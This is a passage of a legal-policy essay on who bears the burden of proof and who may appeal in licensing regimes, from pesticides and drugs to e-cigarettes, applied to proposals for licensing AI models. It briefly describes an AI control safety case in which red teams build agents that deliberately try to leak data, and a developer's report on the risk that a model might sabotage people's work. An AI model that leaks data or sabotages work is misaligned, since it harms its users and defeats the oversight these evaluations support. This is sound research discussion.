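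The ruling made it easy to start a case against a pesticide, which the seller then had the harder job of winning. The court could also order a decision if officials delayed indefinitely, so the government could not protect a product by never deciding. The court was more cautious about suspension. It deferred to the Secretary's estimate of the probability of harm and asked only for a better explanation, so DDT stayed on sale in the meantime.

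By then the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken over pesticides, under its first head, William Ruckelshaus. A hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, heard testimony from about 125 witnesses over seven months. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people, and in April 1972 he recommended keeping its essential uses. Ruckelshaus reversed him in June. As Judge Wilkey recounted in a 1973 appeal, the order cancelled almost all uses from the end of 1972, with limited exceptions for public health and quarantine.

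Ruckelshaus ruled against DDT without finding that it had caused cancer in people. He reasoned that DDT persisted, spread and built up in the food chain, and that this established at least "the risk of the unknown". He considered that risk unjustified where safer alternatives existed. Sweeney had treated the same gaps in the evidence as a reason to keep DDT. The two also read the evidence on wildlife differently, so the burden of proof doesn't explain their whole disagreement. The appeals court upheld the cancellation.

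### Heptachlor and chlordane

The next big dispute was about how much the EPA had to prove to suspend a pesticide. Farmers used the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane heavily on corn, and more than 90% of Americans had traces of them in their body fat. In November 1974, the EPA gave notice that it intended to cancel their registrations. In July 1975, it moved to suspend most uses because it expected the cancellation case to take a long time.

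Herbert Perlman, the judge at the suspension hearing, recommended against suspending the chemicals. He was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that they were "conclusively" carcinogenic in laboratory animals, although he accepted that the EPA's head, Russell Train, could reasonably find that they were. Train adopted Perlman's factual findings but suspended most uses. He said Perlman had applied the wrong standard, because the evidence had to show only that the chemicals probably caused cancer in animals. Train also thought the evidence met Perlman's stricter standard.

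The manufacturer, Velsicol, argued on appeal that the EPA had to prove the hazard. A general statute on agency procedure gives the "burden of proof" to whoever proposes an order, and the EPA had proposed this one. The court rejected the argument in November 1976. Judge Leventhal, in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977), read "burden of proof" as meaning only the duty to produce evidence. The EPA had to make an initial case that the chemicals were dangerous, which it had done with five studies on mice and one on rats. Velsicol then had to persuade the agency that the chemicals were safe. Once the EPA had shown a risk, those who wanted to keep the product on the market also had to show that its benefits outweighed that risk.

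In its own review, the court deferred to the agency, asking only whether "respectable scientific authority" supported it, even if other respectable scientists disagreed. The law therefore favoured caution at each step, with one large exception. Train had let people keep using stocks made before the end of July 1975. The court asked the EPA to reconsider this, since chemicals that stay in the soil for years do the same harm whenever they were made.

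The Supreme Court has since undermined part of Leventhal's reasoning by holding, in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), that "burden of proof" in the same general statute means the duty to persuade. But the statute makes an exception where another law provides otherwise, so the seller's burden should survive if it comes from the pesticide act itself. The Justice Department took this view in a brief, arguing that under the act the burden rests "at all times" on whoever wants the registration to continue.

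A pesticide seller can benefit from a formal cancellation hearing even though it carries the burden of proof. It can demand the hearing and, unless the EPA suspends the product, keep selling until the hearing ends. *Regulating Pesticides* (1993), a report for ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, called the formal cancellation process a "historical anachronism" and proposed ending the right to demand such hearings.

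### Chlorpyrifos

The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how much this delay can matter. Two laws govern it. Under the pesticide act, the EPA weighs a product's risks against its benefits. A separate food law requires a *tolerance*, a legal limit on the residue in each food, and the EPA may keep a tolerance only if it finds "reasonable certainty" that the residue does no harm. Food containing a residue without a tolerance is illegal to sell.

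Two environmental groups petitioned the EPA in September 2007 to revoke every tolerance for chlorpyrifos, citing harm to children. The Center for Agricultural and Shale Law at Penn State has a timeline of what followed. The EPA missed a court deadline in 2011 and several of its own. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the West, found the delay reasonable because the subject was complex. Two years later the court called the delay "egregious" and ordered the EPA to answer the petition.

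In November 2015, the EPA proposed to revoke all the tolerances because it could not conclude that people's total exposure was safe. Since the burden of proof was on the seller, that should have been enough to revoke them. But in March 2017, under a new administration, the agency denied the petition. In 2019 it put the burden of proving harm on the groups that wanted the tolerances revoked, rejecting their objections on the ground that their claims lacked "valid, complete, and reliable evidence".

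The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021). The majority held that the EPA had repeatedly failed to find the residues safe and could not leave the tolerances in place without that finding. It gave the agency 60 days to revoke the tolerances or lower them to levels it could find safe. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, partly because he thought the majority had misallocated the "risk of nonpersuasion", or the duty to persuade. The judges had the same scientific record, and one of their main disagreements was over who should lose if it was inconclusive.

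The EPA revoked all chlorpyrifos tolerances in August 2021. In *Chlorpyrifos; Final Order Denying Objections, Requests for Hearings* (2022), it refused every request to reconsider or suspend the ban. Sugar beet growers and others then sued in a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. In *RRVSG Assoc. v. Michael Regan* (2023), the court held that the agency had acted as if it had no choice, although its own staff had proposed in 2020 to keep 11 crop uses. The court called it arbitrary to ban everything without considering a partial ban, and threw out the rule.

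The two courts answered different questions. The Ninth Circuit decided which side loses when the EPA can't find a set of uses safe, and the Eighth Circuit considered whether the agency had to evaluate a smaller set. Because the safety test covers people's total exposure from all uses, dropping some crops can make the others acceptable. Any licensing law with a strict burden of proof raises the same choice between refusing the whole application and approving the part that the applicant has proved safe.

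The Eighth Circuit's ruling restored all the tolerances. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos*, manufacturers have asked to cancel food uses on crops other than the 11, and the agency proposed in December 2024 to revoke the remaining tolerances. It estimated that keeping only the 11 uses could cut the amount applied by 70% from past levels. California, Hawaii, New York, Maryland and Oregon have their own bans. The EPA planned an interim decision for 2026, and the review was still under way that July, when 15 members of Congress pressed the agency to protect farmers' access to the insecticide.

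The United States and the European Union both required the seller to show that chlorpyrifos was safe, but in practice that burden mattered less than the default outcome, which protected the product. An American tolerance lasts until someone revokes it, while a European approval expires unless the authorities renew it, so a seller in Europe also needs a decision in its favour to stay on the market. Officials there extended the approval of chlorpyrifos several times during their review, but in 2019 the EU's food safety agency said it could not set any safe level of exposure, and the approval ended in January 2020.

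### New drugs and dietary supplements

American drug law had a similar weakness until 1962. Approval was the default under a 1938 law, which let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Preventing its approval depended on the persistence of the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey, who kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time.

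The 1962 law, whose costs Peltzman tried to measure, changed both the default and the burden of proof. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and the company had to supply "substantial evidence" that it worked, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Judges reviewing an agency's decision use the same phrase for a much weaker test, as in the heptachlor case. The FDA also applied the new requirement to drugs it had approved since 1938, and hundreds of products left the market because their makers couldn't show that they worked.

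Dietary supplements follow nearly the opposite rule. Under a 1994 law, a company can sell most supplements without approval, and the government must prove that a product is unsafe before removing it. A company that makes a new ingredient must notify the FDA 75 days before selling it and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe, but it doesn't need permission.

The effects were clearest with ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after reports linking it to more than a hundred deaths. A manufacturer sued. It had never had to show that any dose was safe, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah held that the FDA had failed to prove that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court restored the ban for all doses the next year.

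The supplement rule makes sense for vitamin C, where serious harm is rare and a refusal would only annoy people, but it is a poor fit for ephedra. The law sets the same burden of proof for both because it classifies products by what they are rather than by how much harm a wrong approval could do.

### How the standard of proof changes who applies

The standard of proof also affects which applications an agency receives. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow criticised the usual view that the standard should depend only on how sure a court needs to be about the case before it, because people adjust their behaviour to the standard in advance. If it is easy to hold someone liable, fewer people will do harmful things, but some will also give up harmless activities that a court might mistake for harmful ones. The best standard depends on the size of both effects.

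The same reasoning applies to licences. Suppose an application costs $10 million. A lenient test passes 95% of safe products and 20% of dangerous ones, while a strict test passes 80% and 5% respectively. The table shows what a company can expect to earn by applying, before subtracting the $10 million.

| Product | Value of a licence | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | $100 million | $20 million, so it applies | $5 million, so it stays away |
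| Safe, with a large market | $100 million | $95 million, so it applies | $80 million, so it applies |
| Safe, with a small market | $12 million | $11.4 million, so it applies | $9.6 million, so it stays away |

If everyone kept applying, the strict test would cut false approvals by three-quarters. Here it eliminates them, because the company with the dangerous product decides not to apply. It also deters the maker of a safe product with a small market, like the pesticide in Huber's example, and this loss won't appear in the agency's record of refusals. The deterrent weakens if a company can reapply at little cost after a refusal, because even a 5% chance of approval may then be worth pursuing.

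A strict standard deters companies from submitting dangerous products only if they know the products are dangerous. A drug company that has seen worrying results in its own trials might know. An AI developer often can't tell whether its model would do something catastrophic in unfamiliar conditions, so a strict standard would discourage few developers of dangerous models from applying. It would still screen those models, but only as well as the available tests allow.

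### Putting the burden on AI developers

The most developed legal argument for placing the burden of proof on AI companies concerns ordinary harms more than catastrophes. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) proposed requiring a public authority to approve high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring or policing, before anyone sells them. The developer would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The authority would publish the developer's justification, or a summary of it, and review the risks periodically.

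Malgieri and Pasquale argue that fines and lawsuits come too late, and that companies have far more resources than their regulators. They also point out that people come to depend on a product. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, and some users suffered real distress. The authority faced what they call a "double bind", because both allowing and banning the systems would hurt people. It could have avoided this by deciding before release. Such dependence also makes it hard to enforce a burden that falls on the seller only after approval. Farmers, for example, had built their pest control around chlorpyrifos by the time anyone challenged it.

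To keep the scheme manageable, they would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and they suggest the duty might begin once a system affects more than a million people. This brings back part of the double bind, since a million people might already depend on the system when its developer first has to justify it. For a model with published weights, a justification at that stage would come far too late.

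The common objection that nobody can prove a negative defeats only a threshold of zero. Malgieri and Pasquale invite it by asking developers to show that a system is "not discriminatory, not manipulative, not unfair", since no amount of testing can show that a chatbot will never manipulate anyone. But licensing laws rarely require certainty. Food law requires a *reasonable* certainty of no harm, and a regulator with a 1% threshold needs 99% confidence.

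A harder objection to answer is that there is no agreed way to measure what the developer must show. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examined proposals for licensing, registration, disclosure and auditing, and found no technical consensus on the standards or metrics they would need, and no clear way to reach one. Some goals also conflict mathematically. A risk score generally can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once, so a developer told to prove "non-discrimination" could pass one test and fail another. An official who can choose the test afterwards can refuse anyone, and Mowshowitz feared that the scoring factors in the 2024 bill would allow this.

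Guha and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the staff to judge such evidence, and warn that heavy requirements could entrench the largest companies. They compare the fear of AI-designed bioweapons to a 2010 panic over synthetic biology, in which the predicted disasters didn't happen. Like Peltzman's decade of drug data, the absence of disasters since then is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but the point about measurement doesn't depend on it.

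Supporters of licensing answer with the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have written them for decades. The developer states what could go wrong, explains why each danger is unlikely or contained, and gives evidence for each step. A reviewer can then find the weakest step and challenge it, so the regulator doesn't need a universal test of safety.

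*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through the example of a company that uses an AI agent internally and must show that the agent won't leak sensitive data. A red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, builds versions of the agent that deliberately try to leak data in a realistic test environment. The company then has to defend three claims: that the red team got the agent to try as effectively as it could, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the company's estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The company doesn't have to prove that the agent is well-intentioned. A regulator could reject the case by showing, for example, that the red team had missed an obvious method.

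This makes the duty to persuade workable, but it doesn't settle how sure the regulator should be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applied an established assurance method to an argument that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, and found it difficult to quantify confidence in the conclusion. If a developer can't tell 95% confidence from 99%, a law that requires 99% leaves the official to decide what meets that standard.

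Some companies already write such arguments, though no law requires them to. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The written reasoning is useful, but Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met it. In a licensing system, a regulator would set the standard and could refuse a license.

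Safety cases can also become a formality, where the applicant produces the document without having to persuade anyone that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the design flaw that caused the accident. Someone at the agency therefore has to be able and willing to say when the argument fails.

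*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says a licensing system would require developers to make a safety case before development begins. This timing is a further difficulty because there is no model to test yet, so the case can rest only on forecasts, evidence from older models, and promises about safeguards. A regulator could ask for modest evidence of safety before training, much stronger evidence before release, and the strongest before a company publishes a model's weights.

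### When the government must prove danger

The U.S. Constitution may not allow lawmakers to place this burden on the developer. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints on speech, and Duffield objected to the 2024 AI bill on that basis.

The leading case on such licences is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law requiring cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore theatre, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, although the state agreed that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court struck down the system and set out what a valid one would need. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film isn't legally protected. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court, and the court must decide promptly.

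These rules are the opposite of a strict AI licence on every point in this section. The government bears the burden of proof, and delay can't count as refusal. If these rules applied to AI models, a regulator might have to prove to a judge that a model was dangerous, perhaps within weeks. A regulator with good evidence of a 5% chance of catastrophe should refuse a licence if the threshold is 1%, but would probably lose in a court that required proof of harm.

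Much therefore depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program that the government classed as a weapon requiring an export licence. In 1996 a federal district court held that his source code was speech. By their account, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this on appeal to object code, the version that a machine runs and people don't read. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But *Bernstein* isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

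Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect what people write with a model's help, so limits on access could face a challenge even if the weights aren't speech. They still think a licence for releasing models would probably survive, as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards. They are more pessimistic about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

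Courts could uphold a licensing requirement and still put the burden on the government, since *Freedman* allowed film licensing on those terms. The developer is more likely to keep the burden if courts see the licence as unrelated to what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*, because officials did not consider the content of the speech. Courts might likewise see a rule covering any model able to break into power grids as a rule about what a machine can do. But if officials refuse a model because its answers explain how to make a pathogen, the developer can argue that the officials are judging content.

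Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by giving the government the burden of proof in some proceedings, as Trahan's bill does for emergency orders. If they also do this for licences, they should specify how much danger the government has to show. A law that let officials refuse a model on credible evidence of a 1% risk of catastrophe would still be strict, but one that required proof that a catastrophe was probable would permit almost every model.

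## Appeals: who may challenge which decision

Whoever carries the burden of proof, the first decision will sometimes be wrong, and the losing side will want it reviewed. American criminal law usually lets only the defendant appeal, because the double jeopardy rule that Mowshowitz invoked generally stops prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. Alogna (2001), in *Double Jeopardy, Acquittal Appeals, and the Law-Fact Distinction*, notes that this is so even when the acquittal was "egregiously erroneous".

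The limits on appeals by prosecutors have exceptions. *Appeals by the Prosecution* (King and Heise, 2018) lists several orders that prosecutors can often appeal, including the dismissal of a charge, a lenient sentence, and an acquittal that a judge enters after the jury has convicted. In that last case, a successful appeal only restores the jury's verdict. Djukic associates the limits with common-law countries. Prosecutors in Italy and Germany can appeal acquittals, so a legal system can do without a bar on such appeals.

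The usual justification for barring appeals against acquittals is that a government with far more resources than the defendant could otherwise keep trying until it won, wearing down innocent people and eventually convicting some of them. According to King and Heise, Stith's *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* (1990) suggested that the rule also biases both trial judges and the law itself towards defendants. Trial judges risk reversal only when they rule for the prosecution. Appeal courts also see only convictions, which can give them a misleading idea of the typical case. *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* calls one-way appeals "probably the single largest source of avoidable error in the judicial system".

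In *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?*, Khanna (2001) questioned whether the double jeopardy rule reduces wrongful convictions. A prosecutor who has only one chance to convict may spend more on the trial, which could lead to the conviction of some innocent people. Khanna thought the effects were probably small in either direction. He thought the rule was better justified as a restraint on prosecutors who use trials to advance their careers or to target someone's political enemies.

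Both analyses apply to licensing. If only refused applicants can appeal, an official who dislikes being overruled has a reason to approve. If a company has only one chance, it will spend more on its first application, which is good if the money pays for better safety tests but bad if it pays for lobbying.

### The argument for reversing the rule

Mowshowitz's complaint about the 2024 AI bill was that it gave companies a defendant's right of appeal. Spelled out, the case for doing the opposite goes like this:

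1. Letting one side appeal gives it an extra chance to win. This reduces errors against that side and increases errors in its favour.
2. Criminal law gives the extra chance to the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.
3. For some technologies, a false approval is so much worse than a false denial that preventing one is worth refusing many more safe products.
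4. A company doesn't need a defendant's other protections. It chose to apply, it isn't facing prison, and it may have more money than the agency.
5. Somebody other than the company is able and willing to appeal a wrong approval.
6. The law should therefore allow appeals against approvals and restrict appeals against refusals.

The claim about companies is only partly true, since a denial can ruin a small firm and officials can be biased against an applicant. It is also unclear who would appeal a wrong approval, because the people it will hurt may not know about it yet. Even if both claims hold, the argument depends on how much worse a wrong approval must be than a wrong denial.

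### What one-way appeals do to both errors

Suppose a panel and an appeal board each approve 5% of the unsafe products they review and refuse 20% of the safe ones. Suppose also that the board reviews each case afresh, its mistakes are independent of the panel's, and everyone who may appeal does.

If only refused applicants can appeal, an unsafe product is licensed when the panel approves it (5%) or when the panel refuses it and the board then approves it (95% × 5% = 4.75%), for a total of 9.75%. A safe product is denied a license only if both bodies refuse it, which happens 4% of the time.

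If only challengers can appeal, a product needs approval from both the panel and the board. An unsafe product gets both approvals 0.25% of the time. A safe product is refused 36% of the time, because the panel refuses 20% of safe products and the board refuses 20% of the rest.

The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 applications, of which 10% are unsafe.

| Who can appeal | Unsafe products approved | Safe products refused | False approvals | False denials |
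|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 20% | 5 | 180 |
| Refused applicants only | 9.75% | 4% | 9.75 | 36 |
| Challengers only | 0.25% | 36% | 0.25 | 324 |
| Both sides | 5% | 20% | 5 | 180 |

Letting challengers rather than applicants appeal prevents 9.5 false approvals but causes 288 more false denials, so it is the better rule once a false approval is about 30 times as bad as a false denial. Letting both sides appeal has no effect here, because every case goes to the board and the panel's decision no longer matters.

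The break-even point depends heavily on what share of applications are unsafe. If half are, it falls to about 3. If only 1% are, it rises to about 330, so a regulator who thinks a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false denial should still prefer appeals by applicants. Someone who agrees with Ball that the leading AI companies will rarely submit a dangerous model has a reason to keep the ordinary rule, even if the danger would be severe.

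The two bodies' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both will read the same studies. If the board repeats the panel's decision half the time, each rule moves the error rates only half as far, and the break-even point stays at 30. The result is worse if the bodies share only one kind of mistake. Both will miss any danger that no available test can detect, but their doubts about safe products may differ from case to case. If so, appeals by challengers would block more safe products without stopping any unsafe ones.

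The example also assumes that somebody challenges every approval. If challengers contest one approval in ten at random, false approvals fall only from 5% to about 4.5%. If they instead contest half of the wrong approvals and one in twenty of the right ones, false approvals fall from 5 to 2.6 per 1,000 applications, while false denials rise only from 180 to 187. Such a system is worth having if a false approval is at least three times as bad as a false denial.

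Some evidence suggests that selective appellants win more often. King and Heise found that American state prosecutors won about 40% of their appeals that courts decided in 2010, compared with about 10% for defendants. Prosecutors can save their appeals for strong cases, while a convicted defendant often has little to lose by appealing.

### What the losing side knows

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that losing parties often know whether the decision was wrong. Letting them start the appeal uses that knowledge cheaply, because the higher body meets only for the cases they bring. This can be better than spending the same money on making every first decision more accurate.

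The cost of an appeal, like the cost of an application, can deter the maker of a dangerous product. If a licence is worth $100 million, an appeal costs $10 million, and the board approves 80% of safe products and 5% of unsafe ones, only makers of safe products can expect to gain by appealing. Appeals by applicants then cut false denials from 20% to 4% and add no false approvals, so the objection that appeals give applicants "multiple bites at the apple" fails in this case.

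This works only if the company knows whether its product is safe, and an AI developer may not. It also depends on the licence's value. If the licence is worth $1 billion, a 5% chance of winning it on appeal is worth $50 million, so everyone appeals. A legislature could increase the appeal fee in line with the value of the licence, but that would shut out small companies that can't raise the money.

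Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If a board knew that only wrongly refused companies appealed, it could grant every appeal without reading it, but then rightly refused companies would start appealing too. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not find the criticism damaging. A fairly simple remedy for a licensing board is a legal requirement to decide appeals on the evidence about the product.

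Shavell's theory fits refusals better than approvals. When an agency wrongly approves a product, the company is the party most likely to know, but it has no reason to appeal. Neighbours, rival firms or dissenting agency staff may know something, but often less. The theory therefore supports appeals against approvals only if these challengers can see the evidence. If they had a right of appeal but the safety data stayed secret, their challenges would be close to random.

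Appeals also affect decisions that nobody contests. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, pointed out that the threat of an appeal makes officials more careful, and that the threat costs nothing if they avoid mistakes that would provoke one. But if only refusals can be appealed, the threat gives officials a reason to be careful only about refusals.

### Patents

For decades, American inventors whose patent applications fail have been able to appeal to a specialised court, the Federal Circuit, but nobody can appeal to it directly when the patent office grants a patent. Masur (2011) argues in *Patent Inflation* that the office therefore grants almost any plausible application to avoid appeals, and that, as a result, the court hears mostly appeals over borderline inventions. Occasionally a generous panel of judges rules for the inventor. That decision becomes a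 precedent, the office loosens its standards to avoid reversal, and the process repeats.

This can happen even if the court does not often side with inventors. Masur calculates that it reversed the office in about 12% of direct appeals between 1997 and 2010. *Inflation Indicators*, a later reply to critics, gives the examples of software and gene sequences. The office refused patents on both until the court overruled it.

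Ouellette replied that Masur's model underestimates the Supreme Court and leaves out lawsuits between patent holders and alleged infringers, in which courts also rule on what someone can patent. The patent office's funding and its bonuses for examiners could also partly explain why it is permissive. The patent example therefore isn't proof that one-way appeals weaken a regulator's standards, but it shows a plausible way they could. The same effect would be more dangerous in safety licensing, because a rival can still challenge a bad patent years later, whereas a later lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

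Giving both sides an appeal may not restore the balance if one of them is much richer. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, modelled a trial judge with no preference for either party. In the model, a judge who dislikes reversal enough favours the party with more resources, because it can mount the stronger appeal. A licensing official deciding between a large company and a residents' group faces the same incentive.

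### E-cigarettes and the choice of court

Under American tobacco law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". If the FDA refuses, "any person adversely affected" by the denial can challenge it in a federal appeals court. People harmed by an approval have no equivalent right under this provision and would have to find another legal route.

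E-cigarettes came under this law in 2016, when millions of people already used them. The FDA let companies keep selling them while they applied, and it received applications for more than 6 million products by the September 2020 deadline. By January 2025 it had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured and 4 menthol e-cigarettes but none with sweet flavours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025).

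Two of the refused companies made e-cigarette liquids with names such as "Suicide Bunny Mother's Milk and Cookies". The FDA turned them down in September 2021 because they had not shown that the added benefit of sweet flavours to adult smokers, compared with tobacco flavours, outweighed the appeal to teenagers. It did not read their plans for keeping the products away from minors because, it said, no such plan had worked so far.

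The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the refusals, although most other appeals courts had sided with the FDA in similar cases. It held that the agency had misled applicants by telling them they would not need long-term studies and then rejecting them for lack of such evidence. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance, and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, under a looser test, whether it had made any difference that the FDA ignored the marketing plans.

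The case shows how deferential review works. The justices examined whether the FDA had changed its position and, if so, whether it had given good reasons. They did not decide whether sweet e-cigarettes do more good than harm. Since 2024, American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they still give weight to its scientific judgment. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, called the ruling a reminder of this.

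This kind of appeal gives a company much less than a second panel would. The company can win if the agency changed the rules halfway through or ignored the company's evidence, but not just because the judges are less worried about nicotine than the agency is. Deferential review therefore protects applicants from unfair treatment while adding few false approvals, as long as the judges do defer.

Courts don't all follow this rule equally, so it matters which court hears the case. The FDA denied an application from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to keep selling its Vuse Alto e-cigarettes in menthol and berry flavours. On its own, the company could have sued in North Carolina, where it is based, or in Washington. The appeals courts for both places had already ruled for the FDA in similar cases. Reynolds instead joined with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association and sued in the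 Fifth Circuit.

A shop that would have sold a product can challenge the FDA's refusal to approve it. The Supreme Court decided this by seven votes to two in June 2025, in *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), rejecting the FDA's argument that only the applicant could sue. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a shop is "adversely affected" when it loses the chance to sell a product, and that Congress would have written "applicant" if it had meant only the applicant. Under another part of the same law, if the FDA withdraws an approval, only the company that holds it can contest the withdrawal.

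Justice Jackson's dissent, which Justice Sotomayor joined, said the application process is between the manufacturer and the FDA, with no part for retailers. She also objected that the ruling let manufacturers evade the limits on where they could sue. The Court left open whether every party to a joint lawsuit must be entitled to sue in the chosen court. The Congressional Research Service expects that, unless the FDA wins that point, companies can generally pick their court by finding a retailer there to join the suit.

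Being able to choose a court can help a company as much as getting another attempt. If one court overturns 10% of refusals and another overturns 40%, a company sent to one of them at random wins 25% of the time, while a company that can choose wins 40%. Opponents of an approval can also choose a court when the law lets them sue, as it does over pesticides. Under the tobacco law's special provision, only those who want the product on the market can choose. A legislature could remove this advantage by sending all licensing appeals to a single court.

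### Dicamba

The weedkiller dicamba is a good test of appeals by challengers, who won two major cases against it. Farmers had used dicamba for decades, mostly before planting. In November 2016 the EPA allowed Monsanto to sell a version for spraying over growing soybeans and cotton that the company had engineered to survive it. But dicamba can evaporate after spraying and drift onto other farms, where it damages ordinary soybeans, vegetables and trees.

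Farm and environmental groups sued in the Ninth Circuit soon afterwards. The approval lasted only two years, and the EPA extended it in October 2018, before the court had ruled. In January 2019 the court dismissed the case because the original approval no longer mattered, so the groups had to file a new challenge to the extension.

They won in June 2020, even though the judges had to defer to the EPA if substantial evidence supported its decision. The court found that the agency had understated some risks. For example, it had treated reports of damage as possibly exaggerated, when the record showed that many farmers never reported damage. It had also ignored other risks, including the conflicts that drifting weedkiller was causing between neighbours. The court immediately cancelled the approvals of three products, although it acknowledged that this would be hard on farmers who had already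 planted the engineered seed.

Five days later, the EPA allowed farmers to use the dicamba they already had until the end of July, which covered most of the spraying season. The challengers asked the court to stop this, but the court declined. In October 2020, the agency approved dicamba again for five years, with new restrictions. The EPA received about 3,500 reports of damage from the 2021 season.

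In February 2024 a federal district court in Arizona cancelled the new approvals because the EPA had not given the public the required chance to comment. Within about a week the agency again let farmers buy and use existing stocks, and they sprayed through the 2024 season. No one could legally spray dicamba over these crops in 2025. In February 2026 the EPA approved it once more, for two growing seasons.

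Nine years of litigation had kept the spray off the fields for only one full season. The challengers could appeal and won twice, but both victories were temporary because farmers still had stocks and the agency could approve the product again. This was tolerable for dicamba in one respect, because most of the damage is to crops that farmers replant every year. A product whose harm is permanent would have caused it in the first season of use.

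The second ruling also shows a limit of deferential review. The court found that the EPA had skipped a required comment period but did not decide whether dicamba was safe to spray, so the agency could fix the fault by taking comments. Such rulings make agencies follow the rules but only sometimes stop a dangerous product.

### Stays

No court suspended the approvals while these lawsuits were pending. An order to do so is called a *stay*. American judges deciding whether to grant one consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and whether it would serve the public interest.

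Staying an approval keeps the product off the market, but staying a refusal usually changes nothing because the company still has no licence. E-cigarettes were an exception because they were already on sale. The Fifth Circuit stayed the refusals of both the sweet liquids and Vuse Alto, which removed much of their immediate effect. The stays gave applicants who later lost in the Supreme Court more time.

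When an approval is irreversible, a stay that suspends it during the appeal may be more important than the appeal itself. If a regulator lets an AI company publish a model's weights and the company does so that afternoon, a court that overturns the approval a year later can't get them back. The ordinary test for granting a stay fits these cases poorly because it puts so much emphasis on who will probably win. A challenger with a 20% chance of winning might deserve a stay if the harm would be permanent and the stay would delay the company by a few months.

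German law takes the opposite default. A lawsuit against an official permit generally suspends it, even if a neighbour brings the suit, although a court can let the permit holder go ahead. The legislature has made exceptions where delay was expensive, including for building permits and, since 2020, for large wind turbines. As these exceptions suggest, automatic suspension is risky. Opponents can use it to stop a harmless project by delaying it, and a company might pay a group to hold up its rival.

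A licensing law could limit that risk by keeping the automatic stay short. For example, an approval to publish weights might take effect after 30 days. If a challenge raises a substantial question about safety, the approval could remain suspended until the appeal board rules, which it would have to do by a fixed deadline. These delays would apply only to irreversible steps. A company that offers the model through its own service could start at once, since it can stop if the challenger wins.

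### Protecting applicants from biased refusals

Restricting applicants' appeals is a problem if officials are hostile or corrupt. Khanna preferred to justify one-way criminal appeals as a restraint on prosecutors with political or selfish motives. Garoupa and Rizzolli describe a broader theory in which safeguards for defendants are a second-best remedy for prosecutors whose interests differ from society's. Licensing officials can have bad motives too. Mowshowitz, for example, feared that an administration might use the AI bill against Elon Musk.

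But political pressure can also produce approvals. The EPA's inspector general reported in 2021 that senior officials had changed or left out parts of their scientists' work before the agency extended dicamba's approval in 2018. If the reason for allowing appeals is that decisions may be biased, that reason applies to approvals as well as denials.

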